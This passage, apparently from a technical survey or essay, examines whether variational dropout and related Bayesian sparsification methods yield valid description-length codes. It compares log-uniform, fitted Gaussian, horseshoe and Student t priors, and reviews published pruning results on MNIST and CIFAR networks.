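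The 5.5 bits identify the scale of the noise. Single precision covers 254 doublings for each sign, or 508 intervals with equal prior probability, so naming one interval takes 9.0 bits. A zero-mean Gaussian effectively covers five or six of these doublings for each sign. The receiver recovers about 3.5 bits from the random choice among those intervals, which leaves 5.5 bits.

At 5.5 bits each, fully noisy weights throughout LeNet-300-100 take more than seven times as many bits as the MNIST labels encoded without a model. With the narrower limits of 2^(−8) and 2^8 that Kingma and colleagues mentioned, and noise with a standard deviation near 1, a fully noisy weight takes about 1.5 bits. All the weights together take about 400,000 bits, still twice as many as the labels. Only comparisons between networks with the same number of weights remain valid after truncation, because the constant cancels.

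Only a q equal to the prior takes no bits. Under the single-precision prior, half the draws from such a q exceed 1 in magnitude, and more than a third exceed 10^10. A weight could vary this much without harming the network's performance only if it had no effect on the output.

The structured method of Neklyudov and colleagues needs far fewer bits for its noise variables, because it has only one per unit. With the single-precision range, a noise level of about 10 percent takes 8.7 bits. If all 784 inputs and 400 hidden units of LeNet-300-100 had such a variable, the total would be about 10,300 bits. This total leaves out the weights, which the method fits by maximum likelihood with no term for sending them, so a receiver could not rebuild the network from the noise variables alone.

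### Moving the lower limit towards zero

One might take the infinite mass at zero as a point in favour of sparsity, since the prior seems to favour zeros as strongly as possible. To see what it favours, fix the largest allowed size B and let the smallest, A, approach zero. The share of the prior on weights smaller than some δ is

ln(δ/A) / ln(B/A).

With B = 1 and δ = 0.001, this share is 92 percent when A is 10^(−38) and 99.9 percent when A is 10^(−3,000). As A approaches zero, the share approaches one, however small δ is. For a network with N weights, the probability that all of them are smaller than δ is this share to the power N, which also approaches one. Because the likelihood of the labels is continuous and never exceeds one, the evidence Z approaches the likelihood of the network in which every weight is zero.

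If the biases are also zero, the network with all weights zero gives each of the ten MNIST classes a probability of 1/10. The code length −log2 Z then approaches 199,316 bits, the length without a model, and the posterior concentrates on this network. The network is perfectly sparse, but the limit is the same for every set of labels, including labels that a small network could predict without error, so it gives no reason to keep one weight and remove another.

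Variational dropout keeps useful weights, so its networks do not approximate this limit. The approximation gets worse as the truncated prior approaches the log-uniform one. Each doubling of b − a adds one bit per weight to the KL divergence of a fixed Gaussian q from the prior, while −log2 Z converges to a finite value. The KL divergence from q to the true posterior must therefore grow indefinitely, by the identity behind the evidence lower bound.

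### Improper priors that do give codes

MDL theory accepts some improper priors that, unlike the log-uniform prior, give a proper posterior after a few observations. For the unknown mean of a Gaussian with a flat prior, Grünwald and Roos set aside the first few observations, which the sender transmits with the same code for every model under comparison. The code length of these observations therefore cancels in the comparison. The posterior given these observations is proper, and it serves as the prior for encoding the rest.

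*Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* shows that, for Gaussian data with an unknown mean, an improper prior still yields proper predictions if the evidence is finite for every possible observation. The flat prior satisfies this condition and gives the best worst-case predictions, measured by expected extra code length. This optimality also follows from more general work by Liang and Barron. Grünwald mentions their approach as a way to reduce the arbitrary preference for some parameter values that other remedies introduce.

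Even 1/σ, the same function as the log-uniform density, can work as a prior for a standard deviation that both hypotheses share. Makalic and Schmidt use it this way to compare two groups, and Grünwald and Roos use it to test whether a Gaussian mean is zero. Suppose the mean is known to be zero and the only observation is x = 2. As σ approaches zero, the density at x = 2 falls to zero much faster than 1/σ grows. The evidence is 1/(2|x|), or 1/4, so one observation is enough to make the posterior proper.

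A network weight lacks this protection, because setting it to zero does not make the labels impossible. With ten classes, the all-zero network still has a likelihood of 10^(−m) after m labels. Proposition 1 applies to the first m labels as well as to the whole training set, so the posterior is improper however many labels the sender sets aside. If we use a truncated prior, condition on the first m labels and then let the lower limit approach zero, the prediction for the next label approaches 1/10 for each class, so in the limit the receiver learns nothing from the first m labels.

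*Extendable MDL* (Harremoës, 2013) studies how much initial data is needed before an improper prior gives a posterior that can be normalised. For a Gaussian with mean θ and variance one, and a prior proportional to e^(αθ²), more than 2α observations are enough, because the likelihood then falls faster than the prior grows. With a prior proportional to e^(θ⁴), no number of observations is enough. Harremoës uses the word "exotic" for a model in which no amount of initial data can normalise Jeffreys prior, which MDL theory often derives from the Fisher information. Most of the commonly used models he considers need only one observation. With a log-uniform prior on the weights of a standard network, however, the posterior usually cannot be normalised after any amount of data.

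### Infinite complexity in codes without priors

Many MDL theorists use the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, which does not need a prior. For each possible data set, it finds the parameters that fit best and takes the probability they assign to that data set. These probabilities sum to more than one, so the code divides each by their sum.

For two coin tosses, the coin that best fits each sequence gives two heads a probability of 1, two tails a probability of 1, and each mixed sequence a probability of 1/4. Dividing by the sum, 2.5, gives two heads a probability of 0.4 and adds log2 2.5, or 1.3 bits, to every code length. This constant is the parametric complexity, which *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) defines as the smallest constant that makes the lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality. It has the same role as the constant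 −log2 C that variational dropout leaves out. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), the NML code has the smallest worst-case excess length, provided that the sum is finite.

For a Gaussian mean without bounds, the sum is infinite. Grünwald shows that it becomes finite if the estimated mean lies between −K and K, and that each doubling of K then adds one bit. The sender can transmit a bound, rounded up to a power of two, instead of assuming one. This takes roughly 2 log2 log2 K extra bits. The same method would give variational dropout a valid code. Stating one range for the whole network takes few bits, but every weight would still need the extra bits that the range implies.

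Grünwald and Roos describe a more flexible remedy, which multiplies the likelihood by a "luckiness function" v(w) before finding the best parameters. Unlike a prior, v(w) does not need finite mass. Only the sum of the maximised products over all data sets must be finite. The function 1/|w| fails this requirement because it grows without limit near zero while the likelihood stays positive, so the maximum is infinite for every labelling.

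Hron and colleagues compare variational dropout with the Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, and call both non-Bayesian. Grünwald and Roos nevertheless count the Lasso as a form of MDL, because its penalty corresponds to the luckiness function e^(−λ|w|), which never exceeds one.

A defender could make a similar case for the variational dropout penalty by applying the luckiness function to the means and variances of the noisy weights instead of the weights themselves. If the penalty is zero for a removed weight and positive otherwise, 2 to the power of minus the penalty never exceeds one. The training images can be labelled in only finitely many ways, so the sum over labellings is finite, and the training objective plus one constant is a valid code length for the labels. But the same argument works for any penalty that is never negative, including weight decay,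 which does not remove weights, so this broader meaning of MDL cannot explain why one penalty produces zeros and another does not. The constant is also the logarithm of a sum over 10^60,000 labellings and can be as large as 199,316 bits.

A bounded range does not make such a constant informative either. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) examines linear regression with more parameters than observations, where the model can fit any data set perfectly and the NML complexity is infinite. Restricting the range makes the complexity finite, but it then depends only on the volume of the restricted space, not on the inputs or the number of parameters.

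### Noise confined to a line or to points

Hron and colleagues found a second fault in the Bayesian reading of dropout, which would remain even with a proper prior. In ordinary dropout, all the weights leaving an input share one random number s. If these weights have means θ, the noisy weights are sθ, which always lie on a single line through the origin. Sparse variational dropout avoids this fault by giving each weight its own noise.

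A continuous prior over all the weights gives any single line a probability of zero, while q puts all its probability on one, so the KL divergence from the prior is infinite. The bits-back argument leads to the same result. Suppose the input feeds 300 units, as each input of LeNet-300-100 does. The sender transmits 300 grid values but uses random bits to pick only one number, s. Halving the grid width adds 300 bits to the message, and the receiver recovers only one. The grid width therefore no longer cancels, and the net length grows by 299 bits with every halving.

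One fix is to put the prior on s alone. This gives a valid approximation to the posterior of s, but the means θ become ordinary parameters with no penalty, and Hron and colleagues warn that the network may then overfit. In terms of description length, the message would leave out the means, which are almost everything the receiver needs.

Binary dropout has a more severe version of the same fault. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted it in 2016 as variational inference with a Gaussian prior. For each input, their q puts all its probability on two points, one with all the outgoing weights at zero and one with all of them at θ. They replaced the points with very narrow Gaussians, and Gal separately proposed restricting both q and the prior to a finite grid. Either change makes the KL divergence finite, but its value depends on how narrow the Gaussians are or how fine the grid is.

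Hron and colleagues prove that, when q consists of points, both repairs lead to the same objective in the limit. The KL divergence splits into a term that grows without bound and a remainder. The growing term is the same for every q of the same kind, so one can subtract it. They call the remainder the quasi-KL divergence:

QKL(q‖p) = E_q[log2 (q/p)].

Here q is a probability at each point, or a density along the line, while p is the prior's density in the full space. For lines, they prove the corresponding result for the repair that adds narrow Gaussian noise.

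The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so it is not a code length. If q fixes a single weight at exactly zero, the divergence is 1.3 bits under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1 and −2.0 bits under one with standard deviation 0.1. It also changes with the units used to measure the weight. As with the log-uniform prior, subtracting a constant leaves an objective that can be used to rank solutions of the same kind but not to calculate the length of a message.

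The limit is better behaved here than with the log-uniform prior because the prior is proper, so the true posterior exists. In a test case, Hron and colleagues used the quasi-KL divergence to approximate a Gaussian in several dimensions by one confined to fewer. The best approximation keeps the directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does. But the objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence, so adjusting the prior to improve the objective may favour priors that q happens to approximate well. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users of binary dropout usually have to choose the prior's settings by testing them on held-out data.

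## The reply that a proper prior repairs the argument

The improper prior would matter little if a proper one gave almost the same penalty and the same sparse networks. Truncating the log-uniform prior makes it proper, but the results then depend on where it is truncated. Several groups instead built their priors from Gaussians whose widths are also unknown. Their networks were about as sparse as those under the log-uniform prior, but some of these methods don't count the bits needed to send the widths.

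### A Gaussian prior for each weight

The oldest of these constructions is automatic relevance determination, which *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) traces to MacKay, Neal and Tipping. All the weights leaving a unit share a Gaussian prior whose width is fitted during training. If the width shrinks to zero, the unit no longer affects the output.

Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, give every weight its own Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/τ, where τ is the precision. They choose each τ by empirical Bayes, taking the value that maximises the evidence Z. In practice, they maximise the evidence lower bound over both τ and q.

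Only the KL term contains τ. For a noisy weight with mean μ and variance σ² it is, in nats,

KL = ½ [τ(μ² + σ²) − 1 − ln(τσ²)].

The derivative with respect to τ is ½ [μ² + σ² − 1/τ], which is zero when

τ = 1/(μ² + σ²).

The best prior variance is therefore the average square of the noisy weight. At this value τ(μ² + σ²) equals one and cancels the −1, leaving

KL = ½ ln(1 + μ²/σ²) = ½ ln(1 + 1/α).

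As in variational dropout, the penalty depends only on the noise ratio α. If α is fixed, the penalty is constant and training is the same as Gaussian dropout. Molchanov and colleagues had repeated the earlier result that only the log-uniform prior makes the penalty depend on α alone. That is true of priors fixed in advance, but a fitted prior can do the same because it can widen or narrow with the weight.

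The formula for variational dropout contains the same logarithm, plus a term between 0 and 0.92 bits. The table compares the two penalties, with the constant in variational dropout set so that a removed weight takes zero bits.

| Noise ratio α | Fitted Gaussian prior (bits) | Variational dropout (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
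| Infinite | 0 | 0 |

The fitted prior also removes nearly the same weights as variational dropout. Suppose again that the loss rises with the square of a weight's distance from its best value, and that using this value instead of zero saves T nats on the labels. With u = α/(1 + α), the sum to minimise is Tu − ½ ln u. Its minimum is at u = 1/(2T) if T is above ½, and at u = 1 otherwise. A weight that saves less than half a nat, or 0.72 bits, thus gets an infinite noise ratio, and both its mean and its noise shrink to zero. The corresponding threshold for variational dropout was about 0.8 bits.

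### The two penalties in training

Kharitonov and colleagues trained networks with both penalties from the same random initialisation. The table gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Network | Penalty | Test error (%) | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Variational dropout | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 136 ± 8 times |
| LeNet-5 on MNIST | Fitted Gaussian prior | 0.76 ± 0.09 | 132 ± 13 times |
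| VGG-like on CIFAR-10 | Variational dropout | 8.08 ± 0.27 | 38 ± 1 times |
| VGG-like on CIFAR-10 | Fitted Gaussian prior | 7.75 ± 0.28 | 34 ± 1 times |

On LeNet-5, the differences are within the spread between seeds. With the fitted prior, the VGG-like network kept slightly more weights and made slightly fewer errors. For that network, Kharitonov and colleagues multiplied both penalties by 0.05 to prevent underfitting, so neither objective was a description length. After training, they replaced each noisy weight with its mean and pruned by setting every mean smaller than 0.01 to zero, rather than by using the noise ratio.

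Nazarov and Burnaev (2020), in *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks*, found the same pattern in networks that compute with complex numbers. They repeated each image-classification experiment five times, over a range of multipliers for the KL term. For a given multiplier, the fitted prior removed marginally fewer weights and gave slightly better accuracy. With either penalty, they could shrink a complex-valued VGG network about 100-fold without losing accuracy on CIFAR-10 if they retrained it after pruning. In a music transcription experiment, the multiplier affected compression much more than the pruning threshold did.

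*Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) derived the same penalty in another way and reported a clearer advantage over variational dropout. On LeNet-300-100, its method reduced the number of weights 81-fold with a test error of 1.76 percent, compared with 68-fold and 1.94 percent for variational dropout. On LeNet-5, it reduced the number 290-fold rather than 280-fold, but the error was higher, at 0.81 percent rather than 0.75. In a separate test without pruning, on a small CIFAR-10 network, the error fell from 44.1 to 39.5 percent.

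Liu and colleagues credit these gains to the proper prior. However, training uses only the gradient of the penalty, which is the same whether or not the penalty comes from a normalised prior. The two penalties differ only by the bounded term, and Kharitonov and colleagues found little difference between them over five seeds. Liu and colleagues report single figures without a spread, so some of the advantage may come from variation between runs.

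### The horseshoe prior and groups of weights

Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) tested both a proper and an improper prior in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*. They wanted to remove whole units and filters, because deleting scattered weights does not shrink the weight matrices. A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position in an image. All the weights in a group, such as a filter, share a scale z, and given z, each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance z².

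The normal-Jeffreys prior is improper and gives the scale z a density proportional to 1/z. If each weight has its own scale, averaging over z gives exactly the log-uniform prior. If weights share a scale, Hron and colleagues' proof applies to z instead of the weight. Setting z to zero removes a group of weights, but the network still gives every label some probability, so the posterior is improper.

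The proper prior uses a half-Cauchy density, 2/(πs(1 + (z/s)²)) for positive z, which has total mass one. The resulting distribution over weights, the horseshoe prior, has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Each group's scale is the product of a global factor, which pulls all groups towards zero, and a local factor, which lets some groups avoid this shrinkage. Louizos and colleagues set s to 0.00001 for the global factor because they considered extra mass near zero essential for sparsity.

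They also used the noise to decide how precisely to store the remaining weights. They calculated the number of significant binary digits from the average variance in each weight matrix, then added one bit for the sign and three for the exponent. In the first layer of LeNet-300-100, this gave 8 bits per weight under the normal-Jeffreys prior and 13 under the horseshoe.

The compression factors below are relative to storing all the weights at 32 bits. The last two columns show the effect of pruning alone and of pruning with fewer bits per weight.

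| Network | Prior | Nonzero weights (%) | Test error after pruning (%) | Pruning | Pruning and fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | Normal-Jeffreys | 10.8 | 1.8 | 9 times | 36 times |
| LeNet-300-100 | Horseshoe | 10.6 | 1.8 | 9 times | 23 times |
| LeNet-5 | Normal-Jeffreys | 0.9 | 1.0 | 108 times | 361 times |
| LeNet-5 | Horseshoe | 0.6 | 1.0 | 156 times | 419 times |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Normal-Jeffreys | 6.7 | 8.6 | 14 times | 56 times |
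| VGG on CIFAR-10 | Horseshoe | 5.5 | 9.0 | 18 times | 59 times |

The proper prior left fewer nonzero weights in all three networks, though only just in LeNet-300-100, and gave a higher error on VGG. Strong sparsity therefore does not require an improper prior. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the priors also differ in shape and only the horseshoe has a global factor. Louizos and colleagues also chose the pruning thresholds by inspection, looking for the gap between two clusters of groups.

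The horseshoe has an advantage over the fitted Gaussian prior as a code. Its variational posterior covers the scales as well as the weights, and the objective includes the KL divergence for both. It also needs far fewer local scales, because LeNet-300-100 has about 266,000 weights but only 1,184 groups, one for each input to a layer.

### The uncounted cost of the precisions

For any fixed τ, the Gaussian prior is proper and gives a valid code, so Kharitonov and colleagues can say that the true posterior exists for each τ. But the sender chooses τ after seeing the labels, and the receiver needs τ to decode.

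Suppose a logistic regression has one weight and two observations, both with x = 1. As τ approaches zero, the prior spreads over very large positive and negative weights, so the two labels almost certainly agree, and the labellings 11 and 00 each have a probability close to ½. As τ goes to infinity, the weight goes to zero and all four labellings have probability ¼. If the sender picks the best τ for each labelling, the probabilities are ½, ½, ¼ and ¼, which sum to 1.5. This violates Kraft's inequality, so the sender must either transmit τ or add log2 1.5, about 0.6 bits, to every message.

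Earlier learned codes had the same gap, but it was usually small because thousands of weights shared a few fitted prior parameters. A separate τ for each weight gives the prior as many parameters as there are weights, and Graves had warned against priors of this kind.

Neklyudov and colleagues studied an extreme case, networks that store information in the variances of their weights. When a weight has mean zero, the fitted prior is identical to q and the KL divergence is zero, whatever the variance. They found that whole layers converge to this state when all their weights share one α, under both the fitted Gaussian prior and the log-uniform prior. In a VGG-like network on CIFAR-10, the information moved from the means to the variances between the 40th and 60th pass through the data. The objective assigns such a layer almost no bits, yet a receiver without the fitted variances could not reconstruct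 it.

Liu and colleagues put a uniform prior on the Gaussian's variance, between a and b, but then choose a single value for it. They give the KL divergence for this choice as log(b − a) and drop it because it is constant. But a single exact value has infinite KL divergence from any continuous density. In practice the term is a large constant set by the numerical precision, as Louizos and colleagues note for exact weights. On a grid with spacing d, sending the variance takes log2((b − a)/d) bits. If variances range from 0 to 1 in steps of a millionth, that is about 20 bits per weight.

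The sender could instead average over the variance, leaving nothing extra to transmit. The prior would still be proper, but it would hardly favour zeros. With variances uniform between 0 and 1 and weights on a grid with spacing 1/256, an exact zero takes 8.3 bits and a weight of 0.1 takes 8.5. The strong preference for zeros comes from fitting a separate variance to each weight without counting the bits needed to send that variance.

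A coarse grid for the fitted standard deviations would reduce the number of bits needed to encode them. If each value is eight times the one before, 85 values cover the range of single precision. Specifying one takes 6.4 bits, and the rounding adds about 0.6 bits to the KL divergence. The total is 7 bits per weight, or nearly 1.9 million bits for LeNet-300-100. The truncated log-uniform prior needed 5.5 bits for a fully noisy weight, so counting the bits for the standard deviations restores a constant similar to the one that variational dropout omits.

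A better code would assign a short codeword to infinite precision, which marks a removed weight. A 132-fold reduction of LeNet-5's 430,500 weights leaves about 3,260. Specifying which weights remain takes roughly 27,700 bits, so the pruned network may still have a short description. As with variational dropout, however, training did not minimise the length of this code. Under this code, the position of an additional weight alone takes 7 bits.

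### Averaging over the precision

Kharitonov and colleagues also considered a Gamma prior on τ, with parameters a and b. Averaging over τ gives each weight a Student t prior with 2a degrees of freedom. This prior is proper for any positive a and b, and the receiver can know it in advance. When a and b are equal and approach zero, it approaches the log-uniform prior.

Neklyudov and colleagues used this relationship to answer the objection. They replaced the log-uniform prior with a Student t prior with 10^(−16) degrees of freedom, which they say gives the same behaviour and a proper posterior. The posterior is indeed proper, and for weights of ordinary size the penalty differs from the log-uniform one only by a constant.

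That constant is very large. For weights much larger than 10^(−8), the density is close to C/|w| with C = 5 × 10^(−17), so the formula for a fully noisy weight, −log2 C − 2.96, gives about 51 bits. If all the weights of LeNet-300-100 were fully noisy at ordinary scales, they would take 13.6 million bits, 68 times as many as the MNIST labels. The weights take so many bits because the prior gives values smaller than 1 in magnitude a total probability of only about 2 × 10^(−15) and puts nearly all its mass on astronomically large values.

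More degrees of freedom would shorten the code. With 0.01 degrees of freedom, a zero-mean weight whose noise has standard deviation 1 takes 4.9 bits. But the penalty then depends noticeably on the size of small weights, so it no longer matches Gaussian dropout across all scales. A fixed proper prior has finite mass, so spreading it evenly over more scales increases the number of bits each weight takes.

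Kharitonov and colleagues ran their experiments with a different version, which keeps the Gamma prior but chooses the most probable τ instead of averaging over it. This adds the negative log of a density to the objective, which is not a code length until someone fixes the precision of τ. The parameter a does control sparsity, because it multiplies the pull on each mean by about 2a − 1. Raising a from 0.505 to 0.520 quadruples that pull. On the VGG-like network, this increased the reduction in weights from 52-fold to 136-fold, while the error rose from 7.46 to 7.94 percent. They capped the noise in these runs and did not rescale the penalty.

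### What happens when the scales are counted

In *SoU-RHS*, Mouallem Rosa and Arbel (2026) varied the penalty on the scales while keeping the prior the same. They trained image classifiers with a regularised horseshoe, a proper prior that also limits the size of filters that escape shrinkage. In one version, the KL divergence for the scales counts as much as the one for the weights. In the other, they multiplied the term for each filter's local scale by 10^(−9), which almost removes its penalty.

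*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (Mouallem Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen, 2026) had shown that as this multiplier goes to zero, the distribution over the prior's parameters concentrates on the values with the highest evidence, which is empirical Bayes. The second version is therefore close to the approach of Kharitonov and colleagues, with one fitted scale per filter instead of one per weight.

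Mouallem Rosa and Arbel removed a filter if the probability that its scale was below a threshold exceeded 0.9. The table shows how many of 3,072 filters remained in their widest networks.

| Dataset | Threshold | Filters left, local scales counted | Filters left, local scales almost free |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 3,072 | 711 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 2,643 | 209 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 205 | 207 |
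| CIFAR-100 | 0.0001 | 3,072 | 890 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 2,607 | 430 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 1,286 | 421 |

At the threshold of 0.001, both versions had an accuracy of about 87 percent on CIFAR-10 and 63 percent on CIFAR-100. In the version that counted the bits for the local scales, most filters that the other version removed had small but nonzero scales. This is likely because the half-Cauchy density is almost flat near zero, so halving a small scale halves the prior mass at that scale and adds one bit. Once a filter's noise hardly affects the labels, shrinking the scale further saves too few bits to offset the added one. When the scale adds almost no bits, even a tiny saving is enough to favor shrinking it.

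This result is more direct evidence about the cause of sparsity than the comparisons between proper and improper priors. Those comparisons show that normalisation makes little difference to the number of zeros, as expected when the penalties have nearly the same gradient. They don't show that a code length produced the zeros, because neither penalty includes the bits needed to tell the receiver which weights are zero. Here both versions use a proper prior, and used and unused filters separate most clearly when the objective leaves out most of the code length for the local scales.

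The experiment is a limited test of description length. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel multiplied the whole KL term by at most one half, so even the first version gave each bit at most half its full weight. On CIFAR-10, a suitable threshold also recovered a small and accurate network from that version. On CIFAR-100, however, pruning their two narrower networks to the size of the sparser version reduced accuracy from about 62 percent to below 3 percent, so the filters with small scales still mattered in those networks.

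Louizos and colleagues also included the description length of the scales, and their horseshoe networks became very sparse. But their prior for the global factor was centred at a much smaller scale, 0.00001 instead of 0.1, and they chose their thresholds by eye. The number of zeros a proper prior produces therefore depends heavily on its settings.

### Priors that count the zeros

*Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) proves that if a proper shrinkage prior meets certain conditions, the posterior approaches the true function at close to the best possible worst-case rate. The horseshoe prior does not meet these conditions directly. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026) applies the horseshoe to networks that generate data.

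These priors are continuous, so a draw from the posterior almost never contains an exact zero. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares two rules for setting weights to zero after inference, using networks with 16 hidden units. One rule prunes each posterior draw separately. The other removes the same weights from every draw, based on their average absolute size, and it removes more weights than the first.

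With a spike-and-slab prior, the code length can include the choice between zero and nonzero for each weight. *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Saha, Liu and Liang, 2024) gives each weight a binary variable that selects a narrow or a broad Gaussian. The method fits a separate probability for each variable, and its objective includes the KL divergence for both the variables and the weights. The pruned networks generalised better in all the paper's experiments. The spike is still a narrow Gaussian, so setting a weight to exactly zero remains a separate step.

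Marković, Friston and Kiebel (2023), in *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction*, first train with an ordinary prior p and then estimate how the evidence would change under a more restrictive one. The ratio of the new evidence to the old is approximately the average, over q, of the new prior density divided by the old. If the new prior puts a single weight at exactly zero, this ratio becomes

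q(0)/p(0).

Under a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so fixing it at zero shortens the code by about 6.6 bits, before counting the bits needed to tell the receiver which weights are zero. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 has a ratio of 0.61, so removing it lengthens the code by 0.7 bits. Unlike Graves's rule, this ratio takes the prior into account and estimates the change in code length.

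A spike-and-slab prior therefore repairs the argument for methods that use it and count the binary choices, but not for variational dropout, whose penalty leaves those choices out.

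## The view that the penalty, not a code, produces the sparsity

Variational dropout can produce zero weights without any code. Training adjusts a mean μ and a noise level σ for each weight, and the objective subtracts a penalty that depends on both. Hron and colleagues therefore interpret the method as penalised maximum likelihood, the family that includes weight decay and the Lasso. If they are right, the shape of the penalty should explain the zeros, whether or not the penalty is a code length.

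### The exact penalty

Earlier work had approximated the KL divergence from the log-uniform prior, but Hron and colleagues found an exact formula. If we write the noisy weight as w = σε, where ε is Gaussian with mean μ/σ and variance 1, the scale σ cancels, as θ did in the multiplicative form. The divergence then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, through the average of ln ε².

To find this average, let u = μ²/(2σ²). The variable ε² has the same distribution as the result of a two-step draw: first a whole number k from a Poisson distribution with mean u, then a chi-squared variable with 1 + 2k degrees of freedom. The average logarithm of that chi-squared variable is ψ(½ + k) + ln 2, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the log of the gamma function. In nats, the result is

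KL = constant + ½ e^(−u) Σ ψ(½ + k) u^k / k!, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Since the noise ratio α is σ²/μ², u equals 1/(2α). The 2017 paper gives it as 1/α, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.

The derivative with respect to u is simpler:

D(√u)/√u, where D(x) = e^(−x²) ∫ e^(t²) dt from 0 to x.

D is Dawson's integral, which standard numerical libraries compute, so training can use exact gradients. The derivative is 1 at u = 0, about 0.54 at u = 1 and close to 1/(2u) for large u. It is always positive because the integrand is positive, so the penalty rises strictly with u. Its only minimum is at u = 0, where the noise is infinitely large relative to the mean.

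Training can reach this minimum in the additive form, where it adjusts μ and σ separately, because u is zero whenever μ = 0 and σ is positive. In the original multiplicative form, training adjusts θ and α, and u = 1/(2α) only approaches zero as α grows without limit. Setting θ to zero doesn't help, because that also removes the noise. Hron and colleagues conclude that the two forms are not equivalent, and suggest that this partly explains why Kingma and colleagues did not report the sparsity that Molchanov and colleagues later found.

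Under the penalised-likelihood reading, the multiplier on the KL term is an ordinary setting that trades sparsity against fit. Hron and colleagues point out that any positive multiplier is allowed once the Bayesian interpretation is dropped. Some experiments used multipliers of one third or 0.05, which are not valid if the objective is a description length.

### Noise that adapts to the size of a weight

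The formula gives the penalty on a mean and a noise level together. To compare it with weight decay or the Lasso, we need the penalty on the weight alone, with the noise level optimized for that weight. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk, 2021) derives this penalty for linear regression, where the result is exact.

Suppose the prediction for an example is the sum of its inputs x_j times the weights w_j, and training multiplies each weight by independent noise with mean 1 and variance α_j. The noise doesn't change the average prediction, but it gives the prediction a variance of Σ x_j² w_j² α_j, which adds to the expected squared error. If the inputs are scaled so that each has an average square of 1, this variance averages Σ α_j w_j² over the examples. With n examples and output noise of variance 1, the noise in each weight w_j therefore adds ½ n α_j w_j²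 nats to the expected code length of the outputs.

For a fixed α, this is weight decay. But variational dropout also trains α, so the full penalty on a weight is

Ω(w) = the minimum over α of { ½ n α w² + KL(α) }.

For each α, the expression in braces is a straight line when plotted against w². Ω is the lowest of these lines at each value of w², so its curve can bend downwards but never upwards, and it grows no faster than w². LeJeune and colleagues also prove the converse, that every penalty concave in w² corresponds to some rule for adapting noise to the weights. Any smooth rule that gives larger weights a lower noise ratio leads to such a penalty. Large weights then receive less noise and less pull towards zero than small weights.

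For variational dropout, we can calculate Ω from the exact formula. A convenient unit for a weight is 1/√n, the standard error of its least-squares estimate when the inputs are uncorrelated. The penalty is 0.14 bits for a weight of 0.1 standard errors, 1.3 bits for one standard error, 5.0 bits for ten and 8.3 bits for a hundred. Near zero it is proportional to the weight's size, like the Lasso penalty, and for large weights it grows like the logarithm of that size. LeJeune and colleagues note that it resembles the log-sum penalty, c ln(|w| + ε), an older tool for recovering sparse signals.

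Ω produces exact zeros because its slope, unlike that of weight decay, does not fade as the weight shrinks. If t is the weight in standard errors and t̂ is its least-squares value, training minimises ½(t − t̂)² + Ω(t) in nats. At zero, the slope of Ω is 1 and the slope of the data term is −t̂, so the minimum is at exactly zero if t̂ is below 1. Such a weight would save less than half a nat on the outputs, which is the same threshold as for the Gaussian prior fitted to each weight.

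The same calculation shows why a penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the weight is not enough to produce sparsity. Kingma and colleagues never let α exceed 1. Under that cap, every weight smaller than 0.85 standard errors has α = 1, and its penalty is ½t² plus a constant, which is ordinary weight decay. A weight with t̂ = 1 then shrinks to 0.5 instead of zero. The cap is therefore another possible explanation for the missing sparsity in 2015, besides the difference between the two forms.

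The noise does serve one necessary purpose if we start from the log-uniform prior. Without it, the penalty would be ln|w|, which falls without limit as w approaches zero. LeJeune and colleagues observe that the minimum would then be a network with every weight at zero. Choosing the best amount of noise makes the penalty finite at zero, with a corner there, so useful weights can stay nonzero.

### Training with the penalty and no noise

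If the penalty produces the sparsity, a similar penalty without noise should also produce it. LeJeune and colleagues tested this on LeNet-300-100. The table shows six of their runs.

| Training method | Noise | Test error (%) | Nonzero weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational dropout, additive form | Yes | 3.21 | 2.4 |
| Variational dropout, multiplicative form | Yes | 1.41 | 8.8 |
| The same, without any method to reduce gradient noise | Yes | 1.54 | 59.5 |
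| Log-sum, with a trained decay strength for each weight | No | 2.16 | 5.1 |
| Log-sum, with decay strengths reset at every step | No | 2.88 | 1.8 |
| Log-sum, by ordinary gradient descent | No | 2.93 | 1.9 |

Ordinary gradient descent on the log-sum penalty gave a network with slightly fewer weights and slightly fewer errors than the additive form of variational dropout. The variational methods produced sparser networks as they removed more of the gradient noise. LeJeune and colleagues conclude that the sparsity is entirely due to the log-sum penalty.

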